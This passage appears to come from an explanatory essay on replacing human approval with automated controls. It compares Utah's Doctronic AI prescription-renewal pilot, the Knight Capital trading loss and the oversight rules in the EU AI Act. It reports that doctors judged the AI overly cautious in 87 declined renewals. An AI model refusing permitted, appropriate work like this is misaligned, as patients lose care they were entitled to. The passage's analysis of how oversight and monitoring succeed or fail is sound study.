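|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Don't renew | Agreed | 193 |
| Don't renew | Found the AI overly cautious | 87 |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second doctor reviewed the ones that the first had questioned and considered most of them appropriate. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor thought so raises the figure to 97%. But this method can only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor approved. If the first doctor missed a dangerous drug interaction, the case still counts as agreement.

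The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but two hurried doctors can agree because both missed the same thing. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show the tool is safe to use independently. It adds that a renewal request is sometimes a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

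About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors were approving every renewal, so this is stronger evidence about the AI and the doctors together than about the AI alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

It is also unclear what result would be good enough. The agreement's Phase One benchmarks include the AI's approval rate and how often it agrees with doctors, but the list gives no pass mark for either. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where the AI has been too cautious. That would reduce the false alarms, but it could also let more harmful renewals through, and the agreement rates collected before the change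 wouldn't show how many.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. Officials have since removed one drug from the list and tightened the requirements for continuity of care. Seven months after the pilot began, it was still in Phase One, with a doctor approving every renewal, but the wider program kept growing. In October, the state announced further clinical pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), and two large health systems signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

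### Stock orders and Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Computers send stock orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule requires controls designed to stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates or to have a mistaken price or size. People set the limits, and software applies them before an order reaches the market.

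The rule was already in force on August 1, 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a series of small oversights:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a trading feature called Power Peg but left its code on the company's servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested the old feature again.
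3. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's on-switch for a different purpose. A technician forgot one of the eight servers.
4. On August 1, customers' orders turned on Power Peg on that server. Without the counter, it kept sending orders to the market.

While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The trades left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them.

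Knight had several checks, but none could stop these orders. One capped the price of an order, but it didn't apply to them, and the problem was their number anyway. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in less than a second.

Knight relied on people to watch its main risk display, which sounded no alarm and didn't show the limits, so the viewer had to know them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly find the source. Before the opening, Knight's system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but they weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it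 worked, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

The SEC thought Knight should have had a control that compared the orders leaving its system with the orders coming in. This is a simple runtime monitor, and it could have been built without any knowledge of Power Peg. The SEC also thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. Suppose such a check costs $1,000 and finds half of all faulty installations. With a possible loss of $460 million, it would cover its cost even if only one installation in 230,000 had a fault like this one. Checking an installation is better value than most approvals of single actions, because one faulty installation can cause millions of bad trades.

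The settlement after the incident strengthened human control without bringing back approval of individual orders. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, connected its limits to its orders and responded to emergencies. Knight then had to follow the consultant's recommendations or propose an alternative to any it considered impractical.

Approval at this higher level can fail too. Rule 15c3-5 requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the company had "processes" to comply. The executive didn't notice the difference, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error. Knight's compliance reviews had also never covered what would happen if its order-sending system malfunctioned.

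Some brokers still get these controls wrong. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, describes firms that exempt some types of order from their price controls, set unreasonable limits, or use another company's controls without understanding how they work.

### How the three cases compare

| | Rockets | Renewals in Utah | Stock orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved or stopped the action before | An officer on the ground | A doctor or other prescriber | Traders |
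| What replaces that person | A monitor with rules for each mission | An AI model, with doctors checking a sample later | Automatic limits on orders |
| Main evidence | Shadow flights | Agreement with doctors | The broker's own reviews and yearly certificate |
| If the machine fails | Nobody on the ground can take over | The patient may take the wrong medicine, and can sue | Losses grow until someone disconnects the system |
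| Current position | Standard, with an exception for some test programs until 2030 | Doctors still approved every renewal after seven months | Standard |

The case for acting without sign-off is strongest for the rocket, because a person had almost no time to decide and analysts can express the danger as a rule. Both reasons also apply to the F-16's automatic recovery from a dive. Stock orders are just as fast, and limits on them are just as easy to write, but Knight hadn't connected its limits to its orders. A prescription renewal, however, can usually wait for a doctor, and no short rule covers everything that might make it harmful. The case for removing the doctor therefore has to rest on cost and access to care, which Utah hasn't measured yet, and on error rates, which can't be fully determined from agreement between doctors and the AI.

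### What the law requires

Rule 15c3-5 permits action without individual approval. It regulates the controls and holds the broker responsible for them. Utah's agreement with a single company, Doctronic, works similarly. Doctronic is responsible for monitoring its system, harmed patients keep their legal remedies, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

The European Union's AI Act starts from the people who oversee a system. Article 14 covers high-risk AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can get a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

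- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

These measures must be proportionate to the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

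Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. An organization could satisfy it with management by exception, where the system acts unless an overseer steps in, if the overseer can really do so. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance from camera images. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

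Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and the drafters were right to see the problem, but making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. In Parasuraman and Manzey's review, training and instructions didn't prevent it. A company could tell its reviewers about the bias, document this, and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything. Reviewers' measured detection rate would be better evidence that the oversight is effective.

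These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Does required oversight protect people or the system?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green also found that the policies still make flawed algorithms look acceptable, since officials can point to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, that person can be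 blamed for a decision the agency and its supplier made when they introduced the system.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a reply to the state's medical board, justified continuing the pilot because a doctor reviews every decision, "ensuring the program is already operating safely at the standard of care." Review ensures safety only if the doctors catch the harmful decisions, and the state didn't cite any measurement of that. The doctors asked for more information on about 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, so they were evidently not approving everything, but that figure doesn't show how many dangerous renewals they would miss.

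Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to show first that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that any human oversight the agency proposes works in practice. The public would then be able to examine that evidence before the agency goes ahead.

One reply is that people in charge do more than catch errors. Patients who receive the wrong medicine need someone who can explain the decision, correct it and answer for it. A public official who catches no individual errors can still suspend a harmful program. On this view, people should keep authority and responsibility even where a machine makes fewer mistakes than they do, because a low error rate can't make up for a society's inability to question or reverse the machine's decisions.

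This is a good argument for giving someone the power to stop the system and the duty to answer for it, but a much weaker one for asking a doctor to approve renewals all day. A doctor who only signs has little influence over which drugs are on the list or how cautious the AI is, so holding that doctor responsible would create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. People at Doctronic and in the state's AI office control those choices, so the argument applies best to them.

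The two positions are compatible if an organization gives real power to the people who answer for a system and tests whether the people assigned to catch errors actually catch them. Utah could run such a test during Phase One by having evaluators slip fictitious patients with clearly unsafe renewals into the doctors' queue and count how many the doctors approve.
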